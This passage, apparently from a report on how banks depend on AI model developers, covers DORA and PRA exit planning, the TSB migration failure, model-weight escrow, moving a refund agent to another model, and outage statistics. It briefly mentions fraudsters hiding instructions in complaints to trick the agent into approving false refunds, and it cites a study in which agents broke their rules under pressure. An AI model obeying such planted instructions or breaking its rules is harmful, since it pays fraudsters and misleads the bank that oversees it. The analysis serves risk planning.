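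The British survey covers a narrower area but comes closer to measuring dependence, because it counts AI systems and records how important firms consider them. Wraight reports that in 2026 third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Their share of all AI systems rose from 33% to 39%.

The number of highly material systems supplied by third parties grew, because firms had more highly material systems in 2026 than in 2024 and third parties supplied a larger share of them. But these third-party systems fell from roughly 5.6% of all systems to 3.7%, because highly material systems as a whole fell from 16% to about 7%.

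A few firms also strongly influence the British results. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems, while almost half of the respondents reported ten or fewer. The 53% could represent many small vendors or a few large ones. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), is more informative. The three most common model providers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms reported, while the top three cloud providers made up 73% of theirs, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. But foundation models, the general-purpose kind behind most agents, were only 17% of AI uses at that time, so the figure for models may be a poor guide to agents today.

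Data from Evident, a company that tracks AI in banking, provide some evidence that the largest banks are spreading their reliance across vendors. Evident collects every AI use that 50 of the world's largest banks have publicly announced. Among the uses with a named vendor, OpenAI's share fell from about half to a third in the 18 months to the end of 2025, according to Digital Journal's *Banking sector signals a move away from OpenAI and towards alternatives*. Banks choose what to announce, and Evident counts a small trial and a large deployment equally. The decline is consistent with the Cambridge survey, because a bank that adds Google and Anthropic while keeping OpenAI lowers OpenAI's share of projects without reducing its number of customers.

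The European Central Bank (ECB) has incident data that firms must report under DORA. In November 2026 it said that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks had started at a third party, and that a few large providers outside the EU do much of the banks' outsourced technology work. None of the incidents had become a crisis for the whole banking system, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). The ECB recommends mapping supply chains to find common exposures. These figures cover all kinds of technology and show where banks' work is concentrated, but not how hard it would be to move. The registers' substitutability scores measure that better, although each bank defines the scores for itself.

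### When every customer has to switch at once

A supplier that one bank can easily replace may be impossible for all its customers to replace together. If a developer with a share s of the total work fails and the others take over all of it, their load is multiplied by:

1 / (1 − s)

If the failed developer had half the work, the others would have to carry twice their usual load, or one and a half times if it had a third. OpenAI's share fell from half to a third among the uses that Evident counted. If its share of all banking work had fallen by the same amount, the extra load on its rivals if it failed would have halved.

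If a developer fails, the amount of its work that the remaining developers can take on depends on their spare capacity. Suppose each could handle 20% more work than usual. If the failed developer did half of all the work, the others could take on an extra 10% of the total, or a fifth of what the failed developer did. They could take on all of its work only if its share was no more than one sixth of the total.

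Banks are a small part of the developers' business, so if other developers gave them priority, there could be ample capacity to handle refund disputes. But software companies, hospitals and governments would be looking for a substitute at the same time, and some might already have reserved capacity. Whether banks could find a replacement therefore depends on the failed developer's share of all customers' work, which no bank's register contains.

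The cause of the failure also matters. If a government ordered a developer to stop, as in June 2026, the data centres would still be running, and other developers might be able to rent them to expand. This would take time, though probably less than building new data centres. A failure at a cloud provider could make the data centres unavailable as well.

Every bank's register could therefore be correct even though the registers together overstate how easily banks could switch. If 200 banks all describe their developer as "easily substitutable" and all have the same alternative in mind, each may be right that it could switch alone, but the alternative might not be able to take on all 200 at once. A supervisor could detect this by counting how many banks name each alternative, but banks are currently allowed to leave that field blank.

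### When the second model makes the same mistake

A second developer protects a bank less if its model has the same faults as the first developer's. If two models each decided 4% of disputes wrongly and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.16% of disputes. If the second model was instead wrong on half of the disputes that the first got wrong, both would be wrong on 2%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models choosing among the wrong ones at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but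 larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

The 60% figure concerns which wrong answer the models chose, but a refund decision usually has only one wrong answer. The invented bank would care more about how often two models fail on the same disputes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a measure closer to this, adjusted for the overlap expected by chance given the models' accuracy. It found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Both papers rely largely on test questions and since-replaced models, so a bank can't use them to estimate how often today's models would wrongly approve the same refund. But their findings make it unsafe to assume that the errors are independent.

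If a model stops for a reason unrelated to its judgement, such as an outage or a government order, another developer's model can take over even if both make the same mistakes, though the quality of the work may change. The substitution is riskier when the bank has stopped a model for making bad decisions, because the substitute may make them too. If strangers had found wording that made the refund agent approve false claims, the bank would have to test that wording on the substitute before letting it pay anyone, and staff would have to settle the disputes in the meantime.

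## Exit plans and the contract rights behind them

When a bank stops an agent for making bad decisions and can't yet trust a substitute, people have to take over the work. DORA requires banks to plan for this. They must have an exit plan for every technology service that supports a critical or important function, and their contracts must include rights that make it possible to leave the supplier. Bank supervision tries to secure switch-over control mainly through these requirements, but many of them depend on the supplier still being in business and able to help.

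### What an exit plan has to cover

Article 28 of the EU's DORA requires a bank to plan for cases where the supplier fails, its service gets worse, a fault on its side disrupts the bank's business, or the bank has grounds to end the contract. In each case, the bank must be able to leave the contract without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its service to customers.

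The bank must therefore identify alternatives and write a transition plan for moving the service and the bank's data from the supplier to another supplier or in-house. It also needs contingency measures to keep the business running in the meantime. Exit plans must be documented, "sufficiently tested" and reviewed periodically. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* states that banks must test some of these plans at least once a year, but Article 28 sets no interval.

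Delegated Regulation 2024/1773, one of the detailed rules under DORA, requires a separate exit plan for each contract. According to Advisera's *CDR 2024-1773 Article 10*, which reproduces the text, the plan must take into account persistent interruptions, failed service and unexpected termination. It must also be realistic, and its timetable must fit the contract's exit terms.

The invented bank's plan could pass this last test, because the four months it needs fit within its software firm's notice period. The plan would still be too slow if the model developer withdrew the model with less than four months' notice.

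### What the contract has to contain

Under Article 28, a bank must be able to end a technology contract if the supplier seriously breaks the law or the contract, or shows weaknesses in managing its technology risks, particularly in protecting data. The bank must also be able to end the contract if its monitoring reveals changes that could affect the service, or if the contract prevents the supervisor from overseeing the bank effectively.

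Article 30 requires all technology contracts to include termination rights with minimum notice periods. The contract must also require the supplier to notify the bank before moving the service or the data to another country or region. If the contract ends, or the supplier becomes insolvent or closes, the supplier must return the bank's data in an easily accessible format. It must also help with incidents related to its service, free or at a price agreed beforehand.

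Contracts for critical or important functions must also require the supplier to keep providing the service for an adequate transition period while the bank moves elsewhere, to report any development that might materially affect its ability to deliver, and to test its contingency plans. They must give the bank and its supervisor unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier, though the parties may agree on another form of assurance if an audit would affect other customers' rights.

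None of these terms gives the bank the right to have a running agent stopped immediately. Ending a contract takes much longer than stopping a program, and the duty to help with incidents does not specify a response time. A bank that wants its software firm to answer the phone within five minutes and turn off the agent within ten has to negotiate for that.

### Planned and stressed exits in Britain

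The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the safety and soundness of British banks. Its supervisory statement *SS2/21* distinguishes a planned exit, which a bank chooses for commercial, performance or strategic reasons, from a stressed exit, such as one that follows a supplier's insolvency. The PRA expects banks to plan for both but focuses on stressed exits, which it treats as a last resort when other continuity measures have failed.

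The PRA lets a bank choose how to leave a supplier. The bank may bring the work in-house, move it to another supplier or use any other workable method, provided its important services continue. It should measure success by cost, functionality, time and its "impact tolerance", the most disruption to an important service that it has decided it can accept. DORA's wording is stricter on this point, because it requires a bank to be able to exit without disruption.

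Exit planning should start before the bank signs the contract. While checking the supplier, the bank can also look for alternatives and estimate what leaving would cost. If the estimate is too high, it can still decline to sign. Leaving is much harder after the bank has spent two years building its procedures around the product.

Under SS2/21, a bank should agree to important subcontracting only if the subcontractor grants the bank and its regulators access and audit rights equivalent to those the main supplier granted. The invented bank's software firm would therefore have to obtain audit rights from the model developer on the bank's behalf. A small software firm buying the model on standard terms would probably struggle to get them.

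### Services other than technology

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps write the EU's banking rules, published new guidelines on third-party risk on 18 September 2026. They replace 2019 guidelines that covered all outsourcing. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new ones apply to services other than information technology, which remains under DORA. The new guidelines also call for detailed exit plans for services that support critical or important functions.

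The refund agent falls under DORA. If the invented bank replaced it with a call-centre company that settled disputes by hand, that would probably be a non-technology service, which might fall outside DORA. Linklaters' *EBA to extend its outsourcing guidelines to cover all third party risks* gives customer services as an example of such a service in the EBA's draft guidelines. The bank would then need an exit plan for this fallback too.

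A call-centre company may also use AI agents of its own. The guidelines require a bank to record technology subcontractors that underpin such a service if it supports a critical or important function, so the bank might have to list the call centre's model developer in its register. The entry could show that the fallback runs on the same model as the agent it is supposed to replace.

The EBA had not set a start date for the rules when Morrison Foerster wrote in October, but it plans a two-year transition for existing contracts that support critical or important functions. One respondent objected in the EBA's *Response to consultation on draft Guidelines on the sound management* that extending the rules beyond outsourcing would be a heavy burden, because banks would have to track far more contracts.

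### An exit plan for the refund agent

Suppose the invented bank writes a plan for losing its refund agent, beginning with the triggers. The PRA expects a bank to choose measurable indicators before it signs the contract, so the bank might act after four hours without a working agent, or when more than 3% of decisions in a daily sample are wrong. Another trigger would be a warning that someone in the chain intends to withdraw a service. The bank can measure outages and errors itself, but it depends on suppliers for the warning, and in June 2026 the software firms themselves received none.

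The plan then names the person who can activate it. At the invented bank, this is the head of payment operations, with two deputies so that someone is always on call. Fable 5 became unavailable before dawn on a Saturday in Europe, when a committee would have been hard to assemble. The person on call also needs authority to spend money, because the fallback may require overtime or temporary staff.

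The tolerable outage is harder to set. The bank's register allows 24 hours for restoring refund disputes, and staff could probably start on urgent cases within that time. But they can settle only a fifth of each day's disputes, so the backlog keeps growing. If the fallback handles a share m of normal work, the backlog after d days, measured in days of normal work, is:

Backlog = d × (1 − m)

Suppose the bank decides it can tolerate a backlog of five days' work. With staff handling a fifth of the disputes, it reaches that limit after 5 ÷ 0.8 = 6.25 days. To stay within the limit for the 120 days it needs to replace the software firm, the bank would need a fallback that handles 1 − 5/120, or about 96%, of normal work. If 40 trained staff can handle a fifth, that would take about 192 staff.

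Few banks would keep 152 extra people ready for this. The invented bank therefore plans to use its 40 staff for urgent cases and a second agent, built on another developer's model, for the rest. The second agent has to be ready within about six days, so the bank must choose, test and approve it beforehand. The plan also has to keep the 40 staff in practice, since people who haven't settled a dispute for a year may be slow and make mistakes.

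The staff and the second agent both need records of which disputes are open, what evidence customers sent, why the old agent reached its decisions and which approved refunds are still unpaid. Article 30 entitles the bank to get its data back, but an insolvent software firm may have nobody left to send it. The bank can protect itself by copying the records to its own systems every night. The latest copy may still miss up to a day's work, so to avoid refunding a customer twice, staff have to check each case against the payment system before paying.

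The bank could test the plan by blocking the agent for one working day without warning the software firm. It would measure how long staff took to find the records and count how many disputes they settled correctly. It could test the second agent separately on several hundred past disputes. SS2/21 asks banks to manage risks created by the tests, such as data theft. The bank would also need to make sure a test decision could not trigger a real refund.

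The bank keeps three records for the supervisor: the signed plan, the test results and a list of what it changed afterwards. A supervisor could check the bank's arithmetic from a record that 40 people settled 21% of a normal day's disputes, with 2% wrong, whereas a statement that staff "can take over" is weak evidence.

| Step | The bank's plan | Help needed from suppliers | In a stressed exit |
|---|---|---|---|
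| Trigger | Four-hour outage, over 3% of decisions wrong, or a withdrawal notice | Advance notice | The bank finds out from the outage |
| Decision-maker | Head of payment operations or a deputy on call | None | No change |
| Tolerable outage | Urgent cases within 24 hours; backlog of at most five days' work | None | The clock starts without warning |
| Fallback | 40 staff, then a second agent | The old service continues during the move | No overlap between old and new |
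| Data and records | Open cases, evidence, reasons and unpaid refunds | A final export | The last nightly copy |
| Test | One day without the agent; past disputes for the second agent | Support for a full handover test | The bank can rely only on what it tested alone |
| Evidence | Signed plan, timed results and changes made | The supplier's own test results | The bank's own records |

Advance notice, the transition period, the final export and a full handover all fail if the supplier can't or won't cooperate, and the bank's claim against the supplier depends on the reason. A bankrupt software firm may have no staff to keep the service running. A developer under a government order may have plenty of staff and be willing to help, but can't legally provide the model. The transition clause in Article 30 would give the bank a possible claim against the bankrupt firm but very little against the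 developer.

### Software escrow and model weights

SS2/21 suggests escrow as one temporary way to keep a service running after a supplier fails. In software escrow, the supplier deposits its source code with an independent company, which releases the code to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. Escode's *PRA SS2/21 compliance checklist* describes deposits containing the materials needed to rebuild an outsourced service with another provider. Escode sells escrow, so it has an interest in recommending it.

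Escrow could help the invented bank if its software firm went bankrupt. The deposited code would include the program that connects the model to the payment records, and the bank could hire engineers to run it. The deposit would need to be current and complete. The bank could check this by having engineers who had never worked for the software firm build a working copy from it.

Escrow for the model itself would be much less useful, because the bank would also need enough chips to run it. Suppose a developer deposited the weights of a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, for a total of 1,000 gigabytes. If each AI chip had 140 gigabytes of memory, the bank would need at least eight chips to load one copy, and more to handle many disputes at once. If the developer had failed, thousands of its other customers might be trying to rent the same chips.

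The bank would also need the developer's software for serving the model, any separate safeguards, such as classifiers, and specialists who could run a large model reliably. Nobody would be updating the model, so if strangers found a new way to trick it into approving false refunds, the bank would have to find a fix itself.

The release conditions might not cover the event either. In June 2026 Anthropic was solvent and still selling its other models, so a clause triggered by bankruptcy would not have released anything. Giving the weights to a European bank's staff would also have defeated an order that barred access by foreign nationals. A bank that wants a model nobody can withdraw would do better to start with one whose weights are already public, and to test it on machines the bank owns or rents before it is needed.

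Some contracts include "step-in rights", which let a customer temporarily take over the supplier's operation. The PRA has noted that these are difficult to use where many customers share a service. The invented bank could conceivably run a small software firm's servers for a week, but it could hardly take over a model developer's data centre that also serves many other customers.

### TSB's move from Lloyds

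The best-documented failed exit by a bank from a technology supplier was a planned exit. TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in June 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. Its contract let it use them until July 2024. It could leave earlier by having another company run a copy of Lloyds' system or by moving to a new system.

Sabadell, a Spanish bank, bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a British version of Sabadell's own platform by the end of 2017. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the new platform. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), TSB committed to the project without a formal, comprehensive check of whether SABIS could do this.

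SABIS relied on 85 other companies, all fourth parties to TSB, and had no experience of managing service delivery by British subcontractors. By February 2018, two months before the move, its system for managing them still did not comply with TSB's outsourcing policy.

The project ran late from the start. In September 2017 TSB decided it needed a new plan, and nine days later it announced it would move in the first quarter of 2018. The board did not approve the new plan until almost a month after the announcement. When the work fell behind again, TSB ran some tests simultaneously instead of one after another as it had intended, and finished testing the day before the board met to approve the move.

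The new platform had two data centres that were meant to share the work, so that customers could still use their accounts if one failed. TSB had planned to test both together but accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) records that TSB did not document this decision or refer it to senior managers. The FCA found that testing both would probably have revealed a fault that later kept customers out of internet and mobile banking.

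TSB also asked for assurance that its suppliers were ready. SABIS sent a letter on 5 April 2018 citing confirmations from the subcontractors it considered critical. Some of these confirmations described what the companies expected to do rather than what they had finished, and all but one listed outstanding tasks or tests. TSB did not ask for an updated letter.

TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but many customers could not log in. They phoned instead and overloaded the phone lines, which also had faults. As a result, queues formed in branches where the computers were failing too. The problems affected all 550 branches. Some customers had trouble with payments and debit cards, and there were data breaches.

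TSB could not reverse its move off Lloyds' platform. Its incident guides covered only the first 48 hours, and in its rehearsals it had assumed that staff would fix any problem within a few days. Many problems took weeks to fix, and TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures* reports that remediation and compensation cost £366 million and that the chief executive lost his job.

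In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA wrote that a bank must negotiate a good outsourcing contract and also make its actual oversight "live up to the intent of the contract".

The PRA then fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in April 2023. He had run SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB, and under the Senior Managers regime he was responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) found that he relied too heavily on the letter from SABIS. His statement to the board covered the letter in one paragraph, and the board's papers did not include it. The PRA also rejected the idea that he could rely on the subcontractors' contracts complying with its outsourcing rules.

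Moving a whole bank is far harder than replacing a refund agent, and TSB's new supplier belonged to its own parent group. But TSB had advantages that a bank in a stressed exit would lack. Lloyds' system still worked, the contract had more than six years left, and TSB could have postponed the move. Its worst difficulty was that it could not return to Lloyds' system after the move. The invented bank can avoid that problem by moving a small share of disputes to the new agent first and keeping the old one available until the results are good. In a stressed exit there may be no old agent to keep, so testing beforehand matters more.

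### What supervisors find when they inspect

European supervisors have started to examine exit strategies on site. KPMG's *OSIs update for 2026* reports inspections focused on DORA in Spain, Germany, Belgium and Greece. These inspections are more demanding than earlier technology inspections and increasingly test whether arrangements work in practice. PwC Legal lists inspections of third-party risk and reviews of cloud dependence among supervisors' current priorities.

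There is little public evidence of what these inspections have found, so nobody outside the supervisors can say what share of banks' exit plans would work. However, the PRA's SS2/21 lists good practices from a 2019 review of how insurers planned for the failure of companies that administered their policies. Some insurers named the people who would carry out the plan, estimated how long it would take and showed that they had tested their main assumptions. Those that planned to bring the work in-house considered how many more staff they would need and where they would sit.

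Some insurers had also proposed acting together if a supplier they shared failed. Banks that depend on the same model developer could do something similar, for instance by agreeing in advance which of them would need substitute capacity most urgently. The PRA's list doesn't show how common any of these practices were, and it concerns work that people could take over more easily than the work a model does.

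### Whether banks can really leave a large provider

Banks have objected that leaving a large cloud provider may be impossible in practice. The European Central Bank consulted on a draft guide to cloud outsourcing that told banks to consider, before signing, how hard it would be to find another provider "if an exit is required". The German Banking Industry Committee (GBIC, 2024) asked the ECB to change this to "if an exit is required and possible".

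The proposed wording would have weakened the check by applying the duty only where an exit was possible. A bank examines how hard it would be to leave partly to find out whether it can leave at all. Under the proposed wording, a bank that could not leave could have skipped this examination, even though that is the case where it matters most.

A related complaint is that exit plans exist only on paper. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports that Copla, a compliance vendor, believes many firms consider a termination right and a notice period enough, when in practice they may still be unable to leave the supplier. Copla has a commercial reason to say this, but TSB's experience supports it, since TSB had a clear contractual right to leave Lloyds and was not ready to use it.

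SS2/21 answers part of the industry's objection by not requiring a bank to keep a complete duplicate of its systems with a second cloud provider. A bank may instead combine several data centres, its own machines and backup suppliers, depending on its size and the importance of the service. The PRA may expect more of a large bank that puts its core systems in the cloud. Branches of foreign banks have few options because they depend on their parent company's contracts, but the PRA still expects them to take reasonable steps to identify options, "however limited".

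The objection is stronger for a bank's core accounts than for the refund agent. Moving millions of accounts between cloud providers may take years, so an emergency plan to do it in a week deserves little trust. Refund disputes are separate enough to move, and people can settle at least some of them. But the objection will apply to agents too if a bank gives them so much work that it no longer has the staff, the budget or a second supplier to replace them.

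### How developers' terms compare

The contract rights that DORA requires protect customers far more than the terms that Cobbe and colleagues described, which let AI service providers withdraw a product at will. If the invented bank bought a model directly on such terms for a critical or important function, the contract would lack the transition period that Article 30 requires. Some developers may since have agreed to better terms with large customers, but the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 suggest that other customers still can't count on much notice.

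GitHub gave about a month's notice before retiring models. That would probably also be too short, because under Article 30 the supplier should keep the old service running long enough for the bank to move.

Suspension can come even faster, as it did for Windsurf. DORA does not forbid a supplier to suspend a customer, and a contractual ban on sudden suspensions would also keep dangerous models running. A better clause would allow immediate suspension for safety or security, but require the developer to call a named person at the bank, explain the reason and keep the bank's records available. To suspend for ordinary commercial reasons, the developer would have to give the full notice period.

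The invented bank can't negotiate such a clause itself, because its only contract is with the software firm. It could ask the firm to obtain matching terms from the cloud provider and the developer, and refuse to sign if the firm promised 180 days' notice when its own suppliers owed it only 30. If the bank already buys other services from the same cloud provider, SS2/21 suggests using that direct relationship to examine the provider's resilience in the services the bank receives through the software firm too.

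Large developers may refuse these terms. SS2/21 asks a British bank to tell the PRA if a supplier of important outsourced work will not accept terms that the bank needs to meet its regulatory obligations. One report may not change the terms, but if many banks reported the same developer, the PRA would see a problem that no bank can solve by negotiating alone.

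## Moving a running agent to another model

A notice period gives the invented bank time to leave a model, but someone still has to get another model to do the work. Connecting to a new model is usually easy, and most of the effort goes into adapting what the bank and its software firm built around the old one.

### What has to move

The agent's instructions, usually called the prompt, specify what counts as a duplicate charge, when to refuse a claim and when to hand a case to staff. Engineers refine them by trial and error on one model, so they often include fixes for that model's quirks. Tool definitions describe each action the agent can take and the format in which the model must request it. An Amazon paper, *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, tested automatic translation of prompts between models on 128,000 labelled examples. The meaning of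 instructions carried over reliably, but output formats and each provider's conventions needed adapting. A formatting error matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because a refund request with a misplaced field may fail.

An agent may also keep a memory of earlier work. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested two small open models on 48 made-up histories, with 160 questions on each. When each model read the other's free-form notes instead of its own, accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points in one direction and rose by 9.9 in the other, probably because one model wrote fuller notes. Facts stored in fixed fields survived the change almost perfectly. Repairing the notes without the original records never restored 90% of normal accuracy, but repairing them with the records did so for 34 of the 48 histories in one direction. The invented bank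 should therefore keep the complaints and payment records as well as the agent's summaries.

Fine-tuning, which is extra training on a firm's own examples, generally can't be moved to another developer's model. Gu, Fu and colleagues report in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* that fine-tuned add-ons often work much worse even on a newer version of the same model. The bank can reuse the training examples if its contract lets it keep them.

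The safety filters that a developer runs around its model don't move with the agent either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks in one evaluation. A refund agent has little need for a biology filter, but the bank may have been unknowingly relying on the old developer's protection against instructions that fraudsters hide in complaints.

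Permissions are simpler because they are in the bank's own systems. The new agent should have its own credentials, so that the bank can block either agent without blocking the other. The test suite, a collection of past disputes with known correct decisions, can move unchanged. The hardest part of a sudden switch is handling the disputes the old agent had started but not finished.

### How well old instructions work on a new model

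*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measured losses, from moving prompts written for OpenAI's GPT-4o to other models. It also tests its own method of adapting the prompts, which learns from pairs of prompts that work well on the old and new models. The table shows the percentage of programming problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over repeated runs, on an easy set (HumanEval) and a hard one (CodeContests).

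| New model and test | GPT-4o | New model, old prompt | New model, adapted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, easy | 91.1 | 92.3 | 97.2 |
| o3, hard | 5.5 | 48.6 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, easy | 91.1 | 68.7 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard | 5.5 | 20.2 | 23.8 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the gap between the last two columns, which is what a firm loses by not adapting its prompt. A bank switching models would care more about the first two, because they show whether the service gets worse. Moving to the stronger o3 improved results even with the old prompt. Moving to Llama lowered the score on the easy problems by 22 points, and adaptation recovered half of that. But in a system of four cooperating agents, adaptation lowered the score when only the planning agent moved to Llama.

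A commercial migration went better. Verint, which sells customer service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company compared 11 candidates on 51 of its own questions and 200 from a public set. Both of OpenAI's open models failed to produce the required output format consistently. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem until the team added examples to the prompt. It then answered correctly more often than Claude 3 Haiku, by about 10 percentage points on Verint's questions and 6 on the public ones. Rewriting the prompt for another candidate, by hand or with automatic tools, brought no clear improvement.

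The two results are compatible. Verint replaced an old model with newer ones and could reject any candidate that did worse, but the invented bank might have to accept a weaker model in an emergency.

Average accuracy can also change little while many individual answers change. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) ran prompts tuned for one model on others, using 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Average accuracy fell by only 1.4%, but nearly one in ten answers changed. After a bank switches models, its overall error rate might stay the same even though the new agent refuses to pay some customers whom the old one would have paid.

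Following rules is separate from answering correctly. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the same role, rules and memories, then tested them on 96 workplace scenarios in 12 regulated fields. Some scenarios involved urgency or a manager pressing for a shortcut. The models stated a strong commitment to the rules in all 5,760 runs. With the shared instructions, they complied in 97.1%, 94.5% and 93.8% of cases after someone challenged their first decision. The difference between the last two was within the normal variation between runs.

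Suppose the invented bank handles 5,000 disputes a day and faces this kind of pressure in a tenth of them. A drop of 3.3 points, the largest difference Kang and colleagues found, would mean 16 or 17 more broken rules a day. Asking the new model whether it will follow the bank's policy would not reveal this, so the bank has to test what the model does.

### Why switching may be easier than leaving older software

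Replacing a model is still much easier than replacing a bank's core software. Many developers copy OpenAI's interface, so an operator can often switch a program to a new model by changing the address and password. Willison ran Kimi K3.1 Pro with one command on the day the Chinese company Moonshot released it in October 2026 (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The software around a model may also be reusable. In *HarnessNet* (2026), a set of cooperating agents developed with one small model also worked with two replacements. The replacements failed most of the simulated household tasks by themselves, but succeeded on 69% and 50% of them when used in this set of agents.

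Price is not a major obstacle either. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. If each dispute used 20,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, the invented bank would pay 6 cents per dispute, or $300 a day for all 5,000 disputes. Sending a tenth of them to a second model at that price would cost $30 a day. Many firms already have a second supplier. Patience (2026), in *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic's Frontier Model*, cites a survey in which organisations used models from 3.3 providers on average.

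This case is persuasive for the connection and the running cost, but weaker for testing, which a firm has to repeat for each agent and each model. Each move is easier than replacing a bank's core system, but moves are much more frequent. Verint has had to replace retiring models roughly every 12 months, whereas a bank may keep its core system for decades.

### A switch-over step by step

Suppose the invented bank's model stops responding on a weekday afternoon and the bank has a tested substitute.

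The bank first has to detect the failure, and it can't count on the provider to warn it first. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) describes a ChatGPT outage in April 2024 in which user complaints rose from about 17:30, but OpenAI began investigating only at 17:56 and found the cause at 20:39. The bank could instead send a made-up dispute to the model every minute and raise an alarm after three failures. That test would miss a model that responds promptly but returns bad decisions, so the bank also needs its daily sample of decisions.

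Next, staff freeze the agent's actions by blocking its refunds and holding the payment queue. This is worth doing even when the model seems completely down, because a delayed reply could otherwise trigger a refund after the substitute has taken over the same dispute.

The software then saves the state of every open dispute: the complaint, the evidence, the steps taken and the reference number of any refund. It is harder to decide whether to pass on the old model's full working as well. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through simulated shopping, travel planning and web search tasks, and found that the new model tended to copy the old one's habits from its records. When a small model took over from a larger one in the same family, it completed 28.6% of the remaining tasks with the full record and 14.7% with a summary. When the larger model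 took over, it did better with the summary, completing 29.9% compared with 23.7% with the full record.

A bank moving to a weaker substitute after an outage might therefore pass on the full record. If the bank stopped the old model for making bad decisions, it would be safer to pass on only the facts, so that the substitute doesn't learn from those decisions.

The fourth step is to route disputes to the substitute model, with the version of the instructions written for it. In the example, the software firm does this unless the bank runs its own gateway.

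Acceptance tests come next, while refunds are still blocked. In an emergency the bank has time only for a short test, perhaps 50 past disputes and a few known tricks, to confirm that the tools and output format work. The full test needs many cases, so it has to be done before any emergency. To be 95% confident that the substitute gets fewer than 3% of disputes wrong, the bank could allow at most three errors in 300. A substitute with a true error rate of 1% would still fail that test about a third of the time, so a larger set is better.

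If the substitute passes, the bank lifts the block but lowers the limits. It might cap refunds at £3,000 an hour instead of £12,000 and send any claim above £100 to staff, then raise the limits as checked decisions accumulate.

Finally, staff reconcile the agent's decisions with the payments made and the messages sent to customers. When the first model recovers, the bank should treat moving the agent back as another switch-over, to avoid paying anyone twice.

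If detection takes 3 minutes, the freeze 2, saving 15, routing 5 and the short test 30, the agent is running again after 55 minutes. Reconciliation can continue after that.

### How often model services fail

Many outages would be nearly over by then. Chu and colleagues collected every outage that OpenAI and Anthropic reported on their status pages up to August 2024. OpenAI's API, the service that other companies' programs use, had 104 outages in 43 months, averaging about 76 minutes. Anthropic's had 25 in 14 months, averaging 67 minutes. An outage of average length would not have triggered the invented bank's exit plan, which takes effect only after four hours.

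Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives more recent figures, taken from the companies' status pages on 4 September 2026. Anthropic reported that its API had been available 99.5% of the time over the previous 90 days, which means about 10.8 hours of downtime. OpenAI reported 99.94% for its APIs, or about 1.3 hours.

A particular customer can experience more disruption than these percentages suggest. OpenAI warns that its figures combine all models and types of customer. Chu and colleagues, following OpenAI's practice, counted each minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes of downtime. All of Anthropic's API outages in their data were partial, so 1,675 minutes of outage became 502 minutes of downtime. On this measure, Anthropic's API was available about 99.92% of the time up to 2024 and OpenAI's about 99.82%. If the 2026 figures are comparable, OpenAI's service has become more reliable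 and Anthropic's has become less reliable.

Incident counts are a poorer guide because they can include problems that wouldn't affect a bank's agent. IsDown's *Anthropic vs OpenAI* lists 94 Anthropic incidents in one 90-day period, including a problem with Google Play subscriptions.

### Whether two services fail together

A second service helps during an outage only if it is still running. The time for which both are down is:

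Joint downtime = time the first is down × share of that time in which the second is also down

A service available 99.5% of the time is down for 0.5% of the year, or 43.8 hours. If two such services fail independently, both are down at once for 0.5% of those 43.8 hours, or about 13 minutes a year. If a fifth of the first service's downtime coincides with the second's, both are down for about 8.8 hours a year, 40 times as long.

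On 3 September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both logged incidents between 14:58 and 16:16 UTC, according to Notebookcheck. That 78-minute overlap is six times what would be expected in a whole year if the two companies' incidents were independent, although an incident doesn't mean that every request failed. OpenAI's incident affected ChatGPT and its coding product, so a bank using its API might have noticed nothing. Google reported no Gemini outage that day. Some reports blamed a shared Microsoft data centre region, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a cause, and Microsoft's public outage record has no matching entry.

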